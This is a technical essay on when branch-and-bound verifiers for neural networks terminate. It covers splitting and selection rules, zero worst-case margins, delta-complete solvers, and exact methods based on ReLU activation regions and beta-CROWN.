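This is the certified box size 2m/K with ε in place of m. The factor of 2 depends on which values the upper bound must cover. If it had to cover every value of g in the box, as in the refinement loop, it would be g(c) + K·d/2. The gap would then be K·d, and the box would have to be half as long for the same accuracy.

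The paper finishes the convergence proof by citing a general theorem about branch and bound. The theorem requires valid bounds on every box and, for each ε, a box size below which the bounds differ by at most ε. It applies because ReachLipBnB splits boxes the same way as the algorithm in the theorem.

ReachLipBnB always splits the box with the lowest lower bound, cutting it along its longest side. This can produce only finitely many boxes with a diagonal above 2ε/K, so eventually the box with the lowest lower bound has a diagonal of at most 2ε/K. Its lower bound holds for all of X and its centre is a point of X, so the minimum of g over X lies between that bound and the value of g at the centre. These two values differ by at most ε.

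If the algorithm only needs to decide whether g is at least zero, it can stop as soon as the lowest lower bound reaches zero or some centre has a negative margin.

ReachLipBnB also gives each box the larger of its own lower bound and that of the box it was cut from. Both bounds are valid for the smaller box, so the larger one is too. This prevents the lower bound from getting worse after a cut, and it would also fix the CROWN example, in which the lower bound fell from 0 to −1.

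### Cutting every side often enough

Cutting the longest side in half is an exhaustive rule. Suppose the longest side of a box in n dimensions has length w. Each cut halves a side longer than w/2 until none remains, which takes at most n cuts. Repeating this brings the longest side as close to zero as required.

The rule also satisfies the first assumption of Anderson and colleagues. The square of the longest side is at least 1/n of the square of the diameter, and halving that side reduces its square by three quarters. Each cut therefore multiplies the diameter by at most √(1 − 3/(4n)), so the assumption holds for any λ between this number and 1. The factor is about 0.79 for two inputs. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit image it is about 0.9995, so a single cut can leave the diameter almost unchanged.

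The assumption of Anderson and colleagues holds if the rule cuts the longest side and leaves at least a fixed fraction of its length in each part. They write that it's easy to enforce on any splitting policy by keeping the cut off the boundary of the region, but that isn't enough. If a box has sides 1 and 0.01, halving the short side reduces the diameter by less than 0.004 percent, and halving it again reduces the diameter by even less. No single λ below 1 bounds the ratio of new to old diameter for all these cuts, even though each goes through the middle. Cutting the longest side can also fail if successive cuts come ever closer to the boundary. Charon's policy chooses between the longest side and the side with the most influence on the score of the correct class, so the theorem covers it only if it doesn't keep choosing a short but influential side.

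Verifiers use such policies because splitting the longest side is often a poor choice. Boetius and colleagues use a variant of the BaBSB heuristic, which tries a cut in each dimension, computes quick interval bounds on the two pieces, and picks the dimension that gives the best bound on either piece. The following example shows how such a rule can neglect a dimension forever.

Let t(x₂) = ReLU(1 − |2x₂ − 1|), which rises from 0 at x₂ = 0 to 1 at x₂ = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x₂ = 1. A ReLU network can compute it, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). Suppose the network computes t twice and the copies enter the margin with opposite signs:

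g(x₁, x₂) = 0.75 + x₁ + t(x₂) − t(x₂) on the unit square.

The copies cancel, so m = 0.75. Interval arithmetic doesn't cancel them and instead subtracts the full width of the range of t. That width is 1 on both [0, 1] and each of its halves, so one cut in x₂ doesn't raise the lower bound. On each quarter the width is only 0.5, and the lower bound rises to at least 0.25. Two cuts in x₂ along every branch would therefore finish the proof, but the heuristic evaluates only single cuts. The table gives the best lower bound from each cut on the box that touches x₁ = 0, when the verifier uses interval arithmetic throughout.

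| Current range of x₁ | Best bound after cutting x₁ | Best bound after cutting x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| [0, 0.5] | 0 | −0.25 |
| [0, 0.25] | −0.125 | −0.25 |
| [0, 0.125] | −0.1875 | −0.25 |

Cutting x₁ always looks slightly better than cutting x₂ because it improves the bound on the piece away from the edge, while the bound on the piece at the edge stays at −0.25. In exact arithmetic, the heuristic therefore never cuts x₂.

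The implementation by Boetius and colleagues rounds the estimates to four decimal places and breaks ties at random. In this example, both estimates round to −0.25 after 14 cuts, so the implementation would eventually pick x₂. Boetius and colleagues warn that without random tie-breaking, the heuristic might cut a single dimension repeatedly when the interval bounds are very loose. But random tie-breaking helps only when the rounded estimates are equal, and they state that plain BaBSB doesn't meet the requirements of their completeness theorem.

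Their remedy is to cut the longest side at every k-th level and use BaBSB at the others. Since no cut makes a side longer, the longest side still halves after at most n·k cuts in a row, so the combined rule is exhaustive. With k = 10, the tenth cut in the example goes through x₂. The heuristic then detects the benefit of another cut in x₂ and makes it, which completes the proof.

Boetius and colleagues compared the three rules on 18 fairness problems about small networks that predict whether a person has a high salary, with a limit of 15 minutes per problem. Cutting the longest side solved only 8. BaBSB solved all 18, as did the combined rule with k = 10, which took slightly longer per problem. The guarantee therefore added very little time here, but these networks have only two or three inputs, so the test shows little about larger ones. In another comparison on the same problems, with BaBSB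 as the splitting rule throughout, interval arithmetic solved 14 and CROWN solved all 18. Both kinds of bounds converge, so convergence alone doesn't determine which problems a verifier can solve in time.

### Letting every box have its turn

If m > 0, the loop finishes whatever order it takes the boxes in, because convergent bounds and an exhaustive splitting rule leave only finitely many boxes to examine. The order matters when m < 0, because the loop has to reach the violation while other boxes may remain undecided forever.

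Depth-first search shows the danger. It finishes one half of a box completely before it turns to the other half, which saves memory because the list stays short. Consider

g(x) = min(|x|, 1.5 − x) on X = [−1, 2].

The margin touches zero at x = 0 without going below it, and is negative for x above 1.5, with m = −0.5 at x = 2. It changes by at most 1 per unit of x, so the verifier can use the centre of each interval with K = 1. Suppose the verifier always takes the left half first. Repeated halving of [−1, 2] never cuts exactly at 0, so 0 always lies in the interior of one piece. The centre of that piece is closer to 0 than half the piece's length, which makes the lower bound negative. The margin at the centre is small but positive, so the centre is not a counterexample. The verifier therefore keeps splitting the piece around 0 forever, while the interval [0.5, 2], which contains the counterexamples,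 stays on the list.

Taking the oldest box first finds the violation on the seventh interval, [1.25, 2], whose centre has a margin of −0.125. This order is always fair, because each box waits only for the finitely many boxes added to the list before it.

Charon's algorithm is depth-first. If its initial counterexample search misses the violation, the algorithm depends on its extra stopping rule to end the run near x = 0.

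Other orders can be fair without giving each box a fixed place in a queue. Boetius and colleagues select the boxes with the largest probability. If the inputs have a continuous distribution, repeated splitting eventually makes every new piece less probable than any given waiting box with positive probability, so that box is eventually selected. For ordinary verification on a box-shaped X with continuous inputs, using a uniform distribution means selecting the box with the largest volume first.

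Entesari and colleagues select the boxes with the lowest lower bounds, and this order is also fair if the other two conditions hold. Suppose an undecided box with lower bound −0.01 waited forever. The loop would then keep selecting boxes with lower bounds of −0.01 or less. An exhaustive rule that halves the longest side leaves only finitely many boxes above any given size, so some of the selected boxes would be small enough for the gap between their bounds to be below 0.01. The upper bound on such a box is negative, so the loop would return "violated" and stop. The same argument works for any other negative lower bound, so no undecided box can wait forever.

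## What happens when the worst case lies exactly on the decision boundary?

With convergent bounds, exhaustive splitting and fair selection, refinement reaches an answer whenever the worst-case margin m is positive or negative. When m is zero, it can run forever, even on a network with one neuron.

### A true claim that the loop never proves

Let the network be f(x) = ReLU(x) on X = [−1, 1], and require the output to be at least half the input. The margin function is

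g(x) = ReLU(x) − x/2 = |x|/2.

The requirement holds on all of X, with equality only at x = 0. Interval arithmetic bounds ReLU(x) and −x/2 separately and adds the results.

| Box | Range of ReLU(x) | Range of −x/2 | Bounds on g | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [0, 1] | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−0.5, 1.5] | split |
| [−1, 0] | [0, 0] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | discard |
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [−0.5, 0] | [−0.5, 1] | split |
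| [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | [−0.25, 0] | [−0.25, 0.5] | split |
| [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1] | [−0.5, −0.25] | [0, 0.75] | discard |

The rest of the run repeats the last two rows at smaller scales. The box [0, 2^−k] gets the lower bound −2^−(k+1), the sum of the two lower ends. The loop splits this box and discards the right half, whose lower bound is exactly 0. The left half is the box [0, 2^−(k+1)], which has the same form, so one box stays undecided at every depth.

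Adding any positive constant to g makes the search terminate. With 0.001, the lower bound on [0, 2^−k] becomes 0.001 − 2^−(k+1), which is first nonnegative at k = 9, and the loop returns "holds" after 21 boxes. With 0.000001, it stops at k = 19, after 41 boxes.

Boetius and colleagues state without qualification that this combination of choosing the oldest box first, interval arithmetic and bisection is complete. The example meets all their conditions, since ReLU is Lipschitz and the property function is linear, so their statement is false unless it excludes m = 0.

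The completeness theorem for their own algorithm, which computes probabilities, does exclude the corresponding cases. It assumes that g = 0 has probability zero and that the final claim about the probabilities does not hold with equality. If x is uniformly distributed on [−1, 1], the undecided box [0, 2^−k] has probability 2^−(k+1), so at k = 6 the algorithm can prove that the requirement holds with probability at least 0.99. It can never prove in this way that the probability is 1, because the proven lower bound approaches 1 without reaching it.

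Better bounds sometimes avoid the problem. CROWN treats the ReLU as linear on [0, 1], gets a lower bound of exactly 0 there, and finishes after three boxes. On [−1, 2], bisection never cuts at 0, so one box always has 0 in its interior. CROWN always gives that box a negative lower bound because its lower line has slope 0 or 1. A slope of exactly 1/2 would give a bound of 0, as would neuron splitting, which verifies |x|/2 in one step. All these proofs need a lower bound of exactly 0, which convergence doesn't guarantee.

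### Strict and non-strict claims

When m = 0, the claim "g is at least zero on X" is true. The strict claim "g is above zero on X" is false, because X is compact and so g equals m at some input. For a strict claim, the loop discards a box if L > 0. It returns "violated" if U ≤ 0, or if it evaluates g at a midpoint and gets zero or less.

With these rules |x|/2 is easy, since the midpoint of [−1, 1] is 0 and g(0) = 0. A mirror image of the first example is

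g(x) = |x − 1/3| = ReLU(x − 1/3) + ReLU(1/3 − x) on X = [0, 1].

The strict claim fails only at x = 1/3. Every bisection midpoint is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, so none equals 1/3. The midpoints of the boxes around 1/3 are 1/2, 1/4, 3/8, 5/16 and so on, and the k-th has a positive margin of 1/(3·2^k). The bounds on these boxes are L = 0 and U > 0, so the loop never stops. The non-strict claim about the same function takes one step, because both ReLU terms have a lower bound of 0 on all of X.

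Changing the convention about ties therefore doesn't remove the difficulty. The loop may fail to prove a non-strict claim that is true, or to refute a strict claim that is false.

### Where zero margins come from

Searching for the largest safe size of X leads to a worst-case margin of exactly zero, which would be unlikely if the size were picked at random. Let m(r) be the smallest margin within distance r of an input x₀. Since g is continuous, m(r) changes continuously with r, and it never rises as r grows. The robustness radius R is the largest r for which m(r) is at least zero. If R is finite, m(R) must be exactly zero, because m(r) is negative for every r above R.

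In the running example with x₀ = 0, R is 4/3. A binary search between radius 1 and radius 2 asks the verifier about the following problems:

| Radius | Worst-case margin |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.375 | −0.125 |
| 1.3125 | 0.0625 |
| 1.34375 | −0.03125 |

Each answer halves both the uncertainty about R and the size of the next margin. If g changes by at most K per unit of distance, then |m(r)| ≤ K·|r − R|, so every successful search ends with problems whose margins are close to zero. The certified box size 2m/K is then at most 2·|r − R|, so the boxes near the worst input must be about as small as the remaining error in the radius.

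The search can also test R exactly. With x₀ = 1/3, R is 1, and a binary search between 0 and 2 tests 1 first. The loop never terminates on that query if it bounds each score separately.

Running the verifier on two different radii in parallel avoids this problem if m(r) is zero at only one radius, because at least one of the two runs must then finish. If the two radii divide the interval into thirds, that run's answer removes at least a third of it. This fails if m(r) is zero over a range of radii. For g(x) = min(|x|, 1.5 − x) and x₀ = 0.5, m(r) reaches zero at r = 0.5 and becomes negative only beyond r = 1, so it is zero at every radius between the two.

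No network can meet some requirements with a positive margin. Suppose a credit score f must never fall when income rises. The margin is g(x, d) = f(x + d) − f(x), where x is the income and d ≥ 0 is the increase. Since g is always zero at d = 0, m is zero for every network that meets the requirement.

### Why no program can test for zero in general

Suppose a verifier has examined |x|/2 down to the box [0, 2^−k]. Another continuous function could equal |x|/2 outside this box and dip slightly below zero inside it. If the dip is small enough, every bound the verifier has computed is also valid for the new function. These bounds alone can't justify either answer, because |x|/2 meets the requirement and the new function doesn't.

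The same problem arises for single numbers. *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) calls a real number computable if some program can output, for every i, a fraction within 2^−i of it. Any program P can be used to define such a number a. The i-th approximation to a is 2^−s if P halts at some step s ≤ i, and 0 if P has not halted after i steps.

If P halts at step s, then a = 2^−s. If P never halts, a = 0. The approximations are accurate enough in both cases, because if P has not halted by step i, then a is at most 2^−(i+1). A general test for a = 0 would therefore determine whether any given program runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

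To turn this into a verification problem, let the margin g be the constant −a. Then g ≥ 0 holds exactly when P never halts. If g is instead the constant a, then g > 0 holds exactly when P halts. Therefore, no verifier can be both sound and complete on all networks with computable weights, or even on just the constant ones.

With a tolerance δ, which can be any positive fraction, a program can always establish either a > 0 or a < δ for any computable a ≥ 0. It computes a to within δ/4. If the result is below δ/2, then a is less than δ. Otherwise, a is greater than zero. When a lies between 0 and δ, both statements are true, and the program may report either.

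The weights in a network file are rational numbers, so a ReLU network maps rational inputs to rational outputs, which a program can compare with zero exactly. The undecidability result applies when a program can only approximate the numbers, as with the exponentials in a sigmoid network. An interval verifier is in a similar position because it uses only bounds on g.

### Charon's tolerance

Charon, Anderson and colleagues' tool, checks the strict claim. Its basic version runs a gradient-based search and accepts the resulting point x* as a counterexample only if g(x*) ≤ 0. Anderson and colleagues point out that this version may never terminate, since the search can keep missing the true minimum however small the region becomes. They replace the test with g(x*) ≤ δ for a chosen δ > 0.

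Theorem 5.2 in the Charon paper shows that the modified algorithm always terminates under the two assumptions about shrinking regions and shrinking output sets. After enough splits, the computed output set has diameter below δ/2. If Charon doesn't stop at x*, the correct class leads every other class by more than δ at that point. Every other point of the output set differs from f(x*) by less than δ/2 in each score, so the lead shrinks by less than δ and stays positive throughout the set. The proof attempt must therefore succeed. This argument works for any point x* in the region, so the quality of the search affects only the speed.

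By Theorem 5.4, if Charon does not return "Verified", it returns a δ-counterexample, an input at which the correct class leads some other class by at most δ. For the margin |x − 1/3| with δ = 0.001, a version that tests midpoints stops at the ninth midpoint, 171/512, where the margin is about 0.00065. The strict claim is false because the margin is 0 at x = 1/3, but 171/512 itself satisfies the claim.

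The answer depends on m as follows:

- If m > δ, Charon returns "Verified", since no δ-counterexample exists.
- If m ≤ 0, it returns a δ-counterexample, since "Verified" would be false.
- If m is between these values, or equal to δ, it may return either.

A "verified" result is always strictly correct. A δ-counterexample with g(x*) ≤ 0 is a real violation of the strict claim, which the user can check by evaluating the margin there. If g(x*) is positive, the network may still be robust. Anderson and colleagues describe such a point as within δ of a true counterexample, but δ measures the difference in scores, so the nearest input with a wrong label may be far away or may not exist.

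Also, a tolerance δ that is negligible for one network may be large for another that assigns the same labels. For example, multiplying all scores by 1,000 multiplies every margin by 1,000 but leaves every label unchanged.

In a footnote, Anderson and colleagues note that the change would be unnecessary if the search always found a global minimum, but that such a search would itself be a sound and complete verifier. One would run it once on X and check the sign of the result, without any bounds or splitting. A proof that assumes an exact minimiser therefore assumes that the verification problem is already solved.

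### Delta-complete solvers

Anderson and colleagues took their notion of completeness from *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012). A formula is satisfiable if some values of its variables make it true. To verify a network with a satisfiability solver, one gives it a formula for a violation, that some x in X has g(x) < 0. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the requirement holds.

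The δ-weakening of a formula relaxes each of its conditions slightly. In the form that *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) gives, t ≥ 0 becomes t ≥ −δ and t > 0 becomes t > −δ. The condition g(x) < 0 therefore becomes g(x) < δ. A δ-complete solver always terminates with one of two answers:

- **unsat:** the original formula has no solution, so g ≥ 0 on all of X.
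- **δ-sat:** the weakened formula has a solution, so g(x) < δ for some x in X.

Only a δ-sat answer can mislead the user, because the requirement may still hold. If m is at least 0 but less than δ, both answers are true and the solver may give either.

Gao and colleagues prove that such a procedure exists for all computable functions on bounded domains. Adapted to a margin function, the proof has three steps:

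1. Choose a distance such that g changes by less than δ/4 between any two points closer than this. Uniform continuity guarantees that one exists, and for a computable g a program can find it.
2. Lay a finite grid over X, so that every point of X is within this distance of a grid point, and compute g at each grid point to within δ/8.
3. If some computed value is below δ/2, answer δ-sat. Otherwise answer unsat.

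In the first case, the true margin at that grid point is below 5δ/8, and so below δ. In the other case, every grid point has a margin above 3δ/8. The value of g at any point of X is less than δ/4 below its value at the nearest grid point, so g stays above δ/8 everywhere. For |x|/2 with δ = 0.001, a grid of 4,097 points is enough. The grid includes 0, so the answer is δ-sat although the requirement holds.

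A grid is far too slow for a problem with many inputs, and the tolerant problem is NP-complete even for formulas built from common functions such as polynomials and exponentials. Practical solvers use branch and prune, which resembles refinement. Pruning removes parts of a box where interval bounds rule out a solution. For example, for x − y² = 0 with x in [1, 2] and y in [0, 4], the bounds exclude all y between 2 and 4. When pruning stops helping, the solver splits the box. If pruning leaves a box smaller than a chosen size, the solver returns δ-sat.

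Gao and colleagues state that branch and prune is δ-complete, for a small enough final box size, exactly when pruning meets three conditions. It must never enlarge a box, never remove a solution, and leave only boxes whose interval bounds still allow a solution. As printed, these conditions are not sufficient, because the paper requires interval bounds only to contain the true range. Suppose a function f equals 1 everywhere and the method bounds it by [0, 2] on every box. Pruning that removes nothing meets all three conditions, and the solver returns δ-sat for f = 0 even with δ = 0.5. The proof, like ordinary refinement, needs bounds that converge as boxes shrink.

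The same group implemented the theory in dReal, a solver for existential formulas with nonlinear functions. According to *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014), dReal also produces logical proofs of its answers, which an interactive theorem prover can check. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) extends the approach to statements of the form "there is an x such that, for every y, some condition holds". Global minimization is an example, since it asks for an x with g(x) ≤ g(y) for every y. The theory also covers neural networks as long as their activation functions are computable. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) uses this to show that the tolerant problem is decidable for sigmoid networks.

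The tolerance can also go on the other side. Gao and colleagues allow claims with any combination of "for all" and "there is" over bounded ranges, and they consider both strengthening and weakening a claim. Strengthening "g ≥ 0 on X" gives a procedure that answers either "the claim is true" or "g ≥ δ fails somewhere on X". Weakening it gives a procedure that answers either "the claim is false" or "g ≥ −δ everywhere on X". A user who must not accept an unsafe network needs the first procedure, because its "true" is exact, while a user who wants to reject only networks with a real violation needs the second, because its "false" is exact.

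Gao and colleagues argue that a system that becomes unsafe under a tiny perturbation can hardly count as safe in practice. This is a good reason to tolerate false alarms in engineering, but they acknowledge that it does not apply in pure mathematics, where a statement is either true or not. They suggest retrying with a smaller δ whenever the answer is δ-sat, although the retries may go on forever if m = 0.

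### Answering only when the margin is not zero

Franek, Ratschan and Zgliczynski (2013), in *Quasi-decidability of a Fragment of the First-order Theory of Real Numbers*, give a procedure that returns only exact answers but does not terminate in some cases. They call a statement robust if its truth value stays the same under every sufficiently small change to the functions in it. For example, the statement that sin x = 0 for some x in [−1, 1] is robust. The statement that sin x = 1 for some x in [1, 2] is true but not robust, because it becomes false if the right-hand side of the equation is slightly larger than 1.

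Here "robust" describes a statement, whereas the robustness of a network concerns its labels. Both depend on m. Changing g by less than |m| everywhere can't change the sign of its minimum, so "g ≥ 0 on X" is robust whenever m is not zero. If m = 0, the statement is not robust, because subtracting any positive constant from g makes it false.

A quasi-decision procedure must give the right answer on every robust statement and never give a wrong answer on any other, though it may run forever on those. Franek and colleagues prove that one exists for a class of statements that includes "g ≥ 0 throughout a box". They require, much as refinement does, that a program can compute valid interval bounds on g that become as tight as desired on small boxes. The refinement loop with convergent bounds, exhaustive splitting and fair selection is therefore a quasi-decision procedure for such claims.

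Two tolerant procedures, one with an exact "true" and one with an exact "false", can also be combined into one. The combined procedure runs both and halves δ until one of them gives its exact answer, which must happen once δ is below |m|.

Franek and colleagues defend the exception for non-robust statements on practical grounds. Production errors and unpredictable environments perturb every real system, so engineers look for designs that work despite small changes. This argument suits a robustness claim, where someone can choose a slightly smaller perturbation set. It's weaker for the credit-score requirement, because every network that meets it has m = 0. The procedure may therefore run forever on any true claim, and its guarantee covers only false ones. Proving a true claim requires a different formulation or an exact method.

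### Requiring a margin of ε

Boetius and colleagues suggest replacing the condition "at least zero" with "at least ε" for an arbitrarily small ε > 0, so they regard their exclusion of the zero case as only mildly restrictive. If the loop then returns "holds", every input has a margin of at least ε, and the original requirement holds too. If it returns "violated", some input has a margin below ε, but the original requirement may still hold. For example, |x|/2 is at least zero everywhere, but it fails the stricter condition for every positive ε because it equals zero at x = 0.

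The change also moves the difficult case to m = ε. If ε is chosen without knowing m, the two are unlikely to be exactly equal, and if ε is drawn at random from an interval, the probability that they are equal is zero. But m may still be very close to ε, and the loop then needs very small boxes.

Adding ε to g instead makes a "violated" verdict exact, but a "holds" verdict then means only that g is at least −ε. For example, adding 0.001 ended the search on |x|/2 at k = 9, and the loop had then proved only that the output is never more than 0.001 below half the input.

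### Returning an interval for the worst case

The verifier in *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) maintains a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u on m, and splits neurons until u − ℓ ≤ ε. It returns "Safe" if ℓ > 0, "Unsafe" if u < 0, and the gap otherwise. When m = 0, valid bounds satisfy ℓ ≤ 0 ≤ u, so the verifier can only return the gap. Li and colleagues therefore classify the method as formally incomplete. The two bounds are still more informative than "unknown" because they show how serious a violation could be.

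The upper bound has to be close to m for this to work. PGD, a standard gradient-based attack, is often too inaccurate. Li and colleagues compared it with their own optimisation method on 100 CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation radius of 0.01. PGD's upper bounds were off by 0.17 on average and theirs by 0.0005. With an error of 0.17, no lower bound could bring the gap down to ε = 0.1. Greater accuracy also takes more time. On one difficult image, E-Globe's speed advantage over an exact solver grew rapidly as Li and colleagues raised ε from 0.01 to 1.

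E-Globe's optimiser allows a small error in how it represents each ReLU, so its answers may not be strictly correct. Li and colleagues put the effect on u at less than 0.00001, but when u is only slightly negative, the user should still run the input through the network to confirm the violation.

The printed algorithm also updates ℓ to the largest of the previous ℓ and the lower bounds on the two new subproblems. A valid lower bound for all of X must instead be the smallest of the lower bounds on the subproblems that together cover X. If one half has a lower bound of −2 and the other 0.5, the margin may be as low as −2, but the printed rule sets ℓ to 0.5, so the algorithm can wrongly return "Safe". This may be a misprint that doesn't appear in the code.

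The table compares what each method proves, assuming that E-Globe uses the correct lower bound and does not reach its limit on iterations.

| Method | "Holds" proves | The other answers prove | Behaviour when m = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement with convergent bounds | g ≥ 0 on X | some input has g < 0 | may run forever |
| Charon with tolerance δ | g > 0 on X | the returned input has g ≤ δ | returns such an input |
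| δ-complete solver | g ≥ 0 on X | some input has g < δ | may give either answer |
| Refinement on g ≥ ε | g ≥ ε on X | some input has g < ε | returns "violated" |
| E-Globe | g > 0 on X | some input has g < 0, or m lies in an interval no wider than ε | returns the gap |

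## When does refinement end with an exact answer for ReLU networks?

When the worst-case margin m is zero, a verifier that halves boxes may never stop, because its bounds near the worst input improve without becoming exact. For a ReLU network, the verifier can instead split the graph into its finitely many flat pieces and compute the smallest margin on each piece exactly, so it can tell zero apart from a slightly negative number.

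### Finitely many affine pieces

A ReLU neuron is active at an input if its argument z is at least zero, and inactive if z is at most zero. At z = 0 it counts as both, and its output is 0 either way. An activation pattern assigns one of these two states to each neuron, so a network with N neurons has 2^N patterns.

In the first hidden layer, each z is an affine function of the input x, meaning a weighted sum of its coordinates plus a constant. For all inputs with the same pattern, the same neurons are active and output z, while the rest output 0, so the outputs are affine in x too. The next layer takes weighted sums of these outputs, which are again affine in x, and so on to the last layer. If the property function h is affine, the margin g therefore has a single affine formula for all inputs with that pattern.

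The formula is valid on the pattern's activation region, the set of inputs in X at which every neuron has the specified state. Each neuron adds one linear inequality to the region's definition, either z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0. The regions cover X because every input fits at least one pattern. Many regions are empty. For example, in a network with one input and one hidden layer, each neuron changes state at most once as x increases, so N neurons cut the line into at most N + 1 intervals.

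If X is a box, minimising g over a region is a linear program, because g is affine on the region and the region is defined by linear inequalities. In finitely many steps, standard algorithms either find the exact minimum, which is attained at a corner of the region, or prove that no input satisfies the inequalities. The smallest of the minima over all regions is m. With rational weights and exact arithmetic, the verifier can compare m with zero and return the right answer in every case.

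The property function must be piecewise affine with finitely many pieces. Compound requirements meet this condition because each maximum or minimum can be written by adding one ReLU neuron to N, as in max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). Bunel and colleagues also convert max-pooling layers, which take the largest of several values, into linear and ReLU layers.

The margin ReLU(x) − x/2 = |x|/2 on [−1, 1], on which interval refinement never finished, has one neuron and two regions:

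- **Active:** x is between 0 and 1, the formula is x/2, and the minimum is 0.
- **Inactive:** x is between −1 and 0, the formula is −x/2, and the minimum is 0.

So m = 0, and the claim g ≥ 0 holds. The strict claim g > 0 fails at x = 0, where both programs attain their minimum. For |x − 1/3| on [0, 1], the regions meet at x = 1/3, so the linear programs return x = 1/3 exactly, which is never a midpoint in bisection.

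An exact method can also check that a credit score f never falls when income rises. Every correct network has m = 0 for this requirement. The margin f(x + d) − f(x) uses two copies of the network, so it has 2N neurons and at most 4^N regions.

A verifier rarely needs to examine all the regions. Neuron splitting follows the usual refinement loop, but it divides a problem by picking one neuron whose state can still vary and creating one subproblem for each state. Each branch has at most N splits, so the search creates at most 2^(N+1) − 1 subproblems. Every bound must be valid, and once all the neurons in a subproblem have a fixed state, the verifier must solve it exactly. The bounds don't have to converge, and the selection rule doesn't have to be fair.

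### Splits that contradict each other

An exact solution is still required after the last split, even though the network is then linear. *Fast and Complete* proves that CROWN and similar methods, which propagate linear bounds through the network, may not give the right answer at this point, although they handle linear functions exactly. When they process a split, they replace the neuron by z or by 0, but then minimise the resulting formula over all of X, including inputs at which the neuron has the other state.

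Consider the margin

g(x) = 0.25 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1/2) on X = [−1, 1].

It equals 0.25 for negative x and never goes lower, so m = 0.25. The table lists the four combinations of states for the neurons x − 1/2 and x.

| State of x − 1/2 | State of x | Region | Formula | Minimum over all of X | Minimum over the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | [−1, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
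| inactive | active | [0, 1/2] | 0.25 + x | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| active | active | [1/2, 1] | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| active | inactive | empty | 0.75 − x | −0.25 | none |

No input is both at least 1/2 and at most 0, so the last region is empty. A method that ignores the split constraints still assigns it a bound of −0.25. The verifier cannot discard the subproblem, has no neurons left to split, and cannot find a counterexample because none exists. *Fast and Complete* uses a simpler example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], which is always 0. If one copy of the neuron is set to active and the other to inactive, bound propagation returns −1 as the lower bound.

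The paper's remedy is a feasibility check. When every neuron in a subproblem is fixed, each z is an affine function of x, so a linear program can determine whether any input satisfies all the split constraints. Theorem 3.2 of the paper states that branch and bound with these propagation methods is complete if linear programming detects every empty subproblem of this kind.

Detecting empty subproblems isn't enough to guarantee an exact answer. In the table, it would remove the last row, but the second row would keep its bound of −0.75, even though its region contains inputs and the true minimum there is 0.25. The proof of the theorem assumes that bound propagation gives the exact minimum on every nonempty region, which holds only if the minimisation respects the split constraints. The gap doesn't appear in the paper's example, because the formula for each consistent pattern is 0 everywhere.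 The algorithm avoids the problem by solving a linear program that includes the split constraints whenever bound propagation gets stuck or no unstable neurons remain. The linear program detects empty subproblems and finds the exact minimum on the others.

A contradiction can also appear long before the last split. The combination "x − 1/2 active, x inactive" is impossible whatever the states of the other N − 2 neurons, so a verifier that detects it can discard the subproblem immediately. This removes up to 2^(N−2) patterns from the search.

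### Bringing the constraints into the bounds

Solving linear programs is slower than bound propagation, which runs well on graphics processors. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows how to include the split constraints in the propagation. Its method, β-CROWN, uses Lagrange multipliers, which turn each constraint into an extra term in the function being minimised.

Suppose a split makes a neuron active, so that z ≥ 0 on the subproblem. For any β ≥ 0, subtracting βz from the formula for g cannot raise its value there, so the minimum of the new function over all of X is a valid lower bound for the subproblem. For an inactive neuron, z ≤ 0, so the method adds βz instead. With β = 0 the bound equals CROWN's, and a good choice of β cancels the part of the formula that made the bound loose.

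In the second row of the table, the formula is 0.25 + x and the constraint is x ≥ 0. Subtracting βx gives 0.25 + (1 − β)x, whose minimum over [−1, 1] is β − 0.75 for β between 0 and 1. The bound reaches zero at β = 0.75 and becomes exact at β = 1.

For the empty region, let β₁ be the multiplier for x − 1/2 ≥ 0 and β₂ the one for x ≤ 0. The function to minimise is then

0.75 − x − β₁(x − 1/2) + β₂x.

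Choosing β₂ = 1 + β₁ cancels the terms with x and leaves a bound of 0.75 + β₁/2. This bound grows without limit as β₁ grows, which is how an empty subproblem shows up in β-CROWN. The verifier needs only a nonnegative bound to discard the subproblem, and β₁ = 0 already gives 0.75.

In a deeper network, the method works backward from the output layer by layer, as CROWN does. At each ReLU layer, it subtracts β from the coefficient of every neuron that a split has made active and adds β for every neuron made inactive. Neurons that no split has fixed keep their linear relaxations, whose lower lines have adjustable slopes α. Wang and colleagues prove that if α and β are optimal and the neurons' input ranges are fixed, the result equals the minimum of the linear program with the same relaxations and split constraints. The method can give a tighter bound than that program by also improving the input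 ranges, which are fixed in a linear program.

Every choice of multipliers β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the verifier is sound even if it stops optimizing them early. Theorem 3.3 of the β-CROWN paper states that branch and bound with β-CROWN is also complete. For completeness, the proof assumes that the method returns the exact minimum once every unstable neuron has been split. By the earlier result, this requires optimal multipliers, but the implementation takes only a few steps of gradient ascent and may not reach them.

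The difference matters when m = 0. On the active half of |x|/2, the bound for a given β is −|1/2 − β|. This is negative unless β is exactly 1/2, so a search that only approaches 1/2 never proves the claim. If the margin were larger by 0.001, any β within 0.001 of 1/2 would prove it. Approximate multipliers therefore bring back the exception for zero margins that neuron splitting was supposed to remove, unless the last step solves a linear program exactly.

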